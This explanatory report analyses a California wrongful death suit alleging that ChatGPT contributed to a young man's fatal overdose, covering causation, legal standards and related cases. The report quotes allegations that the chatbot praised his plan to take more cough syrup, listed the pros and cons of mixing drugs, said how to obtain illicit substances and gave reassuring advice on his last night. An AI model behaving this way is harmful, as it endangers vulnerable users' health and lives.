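According to Daily Journal's summary of the complaint, the family also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged dangerous drug use and made it seem normal. Its praise for his plan to take more cough syrup fits this description. So does a screenshot from 1 December 2024, which PPC Land describes as a neatly formatted list of the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. His last question was also about using a second drug to relieve the effects of the first. ChatGPT may not have taught him to do this, but it had treated it as a reasonable option six months earlier.

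Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a more serious allegation from the lawsuit, that ChatGPT told Nelson how to obtain illicit substances. If he got drugs that way, ChatGPT contributed to his supply as well as his confidence. But the report does not specify which substances or whether he acted on the advice, and at least two of the three that killed him are easy to get without a chatbot.

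Nelson was using drugs to cope with anxiety and depression. ChatGPT's memory contained a note about his drug problem before most of the encouragement in the published excerpts, so that encouragement cannot have started the problem. It could have made the problem worse, but drug use often escalates without any chatbot, and someone who takes more drugs will have more questions about them.

The evidence that ChatGPT made him feel safer is stronger than the evidence that it made him take more drugs. He repeatedly asked whether something was safe, and several answers reassured him, including the one about his blurred vision on 17 May. But he cannot have felt entirely safe on his last night, or he would have had little reason to ask about Xanax.

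Turner-Scott believes ChatGPT was a major contributor to her son's death, and she accepts that taking the drugs was his choice. The two views are compatible because people choose partly by how dangerous they think something is.

Investigators would need a record of what he took and when to test whether his drug use rose because of ChatGPT. Purchases, messages to friends and his own reports in the logs could provide this, and a laboratory can sometimes trace several months of use from hair. If he repeatedly took more soon after ChatGPT encouraged him, the family's claim would be much stronger. If he usually increased the amount first and asked about it afterwards, ChatGPT was more likely responding to the increases than causing them.

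### The people around him

The claim that ChatGPT kept Nelson from people who could have helped has the least support, because he still had close friends and had just told his mother at least part of the truth. If ChatGPT had been keeping him from them, it was doing so less in his last month.

SFGATE does not say which day in May he told his mother. If it was after the 17th, the emergency may have frightened him into telling her, and ChatGPT's urgent first warning may even have helped, though this is speculation.

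A narrower claim is more plausible. Having ChatGPT to talk to about his drug problem may have made it easier for Nelson to put off telling his mother. Treatment that began in mid-2024 would have had almost a year to work. But shame or fear of his parents' reaction could explain the delay equally well, and young people hid drug use from their parents long before chatbots existed. The experiments with agreeable chatbots only weakly support this claim.

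On his last night, Nelson was in his family's home and asked ChatGPT for help. Without ChatGPT, he might have woken his mother, although it would have been hard to tell her, hours after the clinic visit, that he had taken kratom again. He might also have searched the web, texted a friend or asked nobody. In the published replies from that night, ChatGPT never suggested that he wake someone or ask anyone to stay with him. That omission made its advice bad whether or not he was attached to it.

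His friends could say whether he had stopped confiding in them and whether they knew about the kratom and Xanax. The clinic's notes would show what he disclosed on 30 May. The most useful part of the logs would be any conversation about whether to tell his parents, including ChatGPT's answer to his question about Zoloft. It would be strong evidence against this claim if ChatGPT encouraged him to talk to them, and strong evidence for it if ChatGPT encouraged him to keep his secret.

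### California's test of causation

California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. A factor usually does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The family's lawyers seem to be addressing that last requirement when they claim, according to CBS News, that Nelson would still be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming.

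The family has to show that ChatGPT's advice more likely than not contributed to Nelson's death. Suppose, using invented numbers, that jurors think there is a 60% chance that the last answer led him to take Xanax and, if it did, a 70% chance that he would have lived without the Xanax. The chance that the answer made the difference is then 42%, which is not enough. The family could still succeed by showing that earlier advice contributed too, since the law allows a death to have several causes.

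The suit could succeed even if Nelson's own choices contributed to his death. California juries can divide responsibility by percentage, and the court then reduces the damages by the dead person's share. If a jury valued the loss at $10 million and held Nelson 60% responsible, the family could receive $4 million. OpenAI could argue that drinking despite a warning made his share very large. The family could reply that a company should expect people who ask about drugs late at night to have been drinking.

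For the claims about missing warnings, the family must show that a better warning would probably have changed what Nelson did. This is difficult because he had already received a warning about alcohol. Their best answer is that it came with a recommendation, so he never received a clear warning.

The complaint also relies on a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. PPC Land cites it as section 1741.46 of the Civil Code, probably a slip for 1714.46. The family must still prove causation. According to the complaint, as quoted by Insurance Journal, OpenAI is liable "if plaintiffs prove they were harmed by defendants' AI-powered product". The law took effect seven months after Nelson died, so OpenAI may also dispute whether it applies.

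### What the family claims and wants

The case is Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation. It names four OpenAI entities and Altman as defendants, and PPC Land lists nine claims.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Defective design (two claims: strict liability and negligence) | GPT-4o was unsafe as designed. Strict liability does not require proof that OpenAI was careless, but negligence does |
| Failure to warn (two claims: strict liability and negligence) | OpenAI did not adequately warn users about the dangers |
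| Negligence through unlicensed practice of medicine | ChatGPT gave personal medical advice that only a licensed professional may give |
| Negligent undertaking, against Altman | He personally took on responsibility for safety and handled it carelessly |
| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful or unfair |
| Wrongful death | The family seeks compensation for its own loss |
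| Survival action | The family pursues the claim Nelson could have brought if he had lived |

Seven of these claims also appear in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed a month later over another death. Only the Nelson suit includes the claims about practising medicine and about Altman. The medical claim fits the facts well, because ChatGPT told Nelson what to take for a symptom. But the Nelson complaint cites a state law barring AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed professional, and that law also took effect after he died.

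The family is seeking compensation, punitive damages and a court order. The order would require the refusals, cut-offs and warnings described earlier, and would pause ChatGPT Health until independent experts certify that it is safe. To support the pause, the complaint cites an outside test in which OpenAI's system missed more than half of high-risk emergencies, including cases of respiratory failure. The test bears on the risk to future users but provides little evidence about what caused Nelson's death.

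### Where the case stands

As of early December 2026, no reports had emerged of a ruling on whether ChatGPT contributed to Nelson's death or of a court filing in which OpenAI answered the claim. In the statement that Insurance Journal quotes, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri did not say whether the company believed ChatGPT had played a part.

The 12 coordinated suits against OpenAI are in the same court. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordinating them, while Adam Raine's father and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. During the pause, the order barred both challenges to the complaints and motions to force either side to hand over evidence.

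The order does not include Nelson's suit, which his family filed three months later. Lawyers can ask to add later cases, and four of the original 12 joined that way, but no published list shows whether Nelson's has. Joining would make it easier to get OpenAI's internal records on GPT-4o, because the families could share the work. It would help less in establishing how Nelson died. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the coordinated cases as mainly about delusions, suicide and psychological decline, whereas his depends on how three drugs interacted.

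In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed a separate wrongful death suit over two deaths to continue. He found that the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on whether the suit should wait and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused anyone's death.

In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in the San Francisco court, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.
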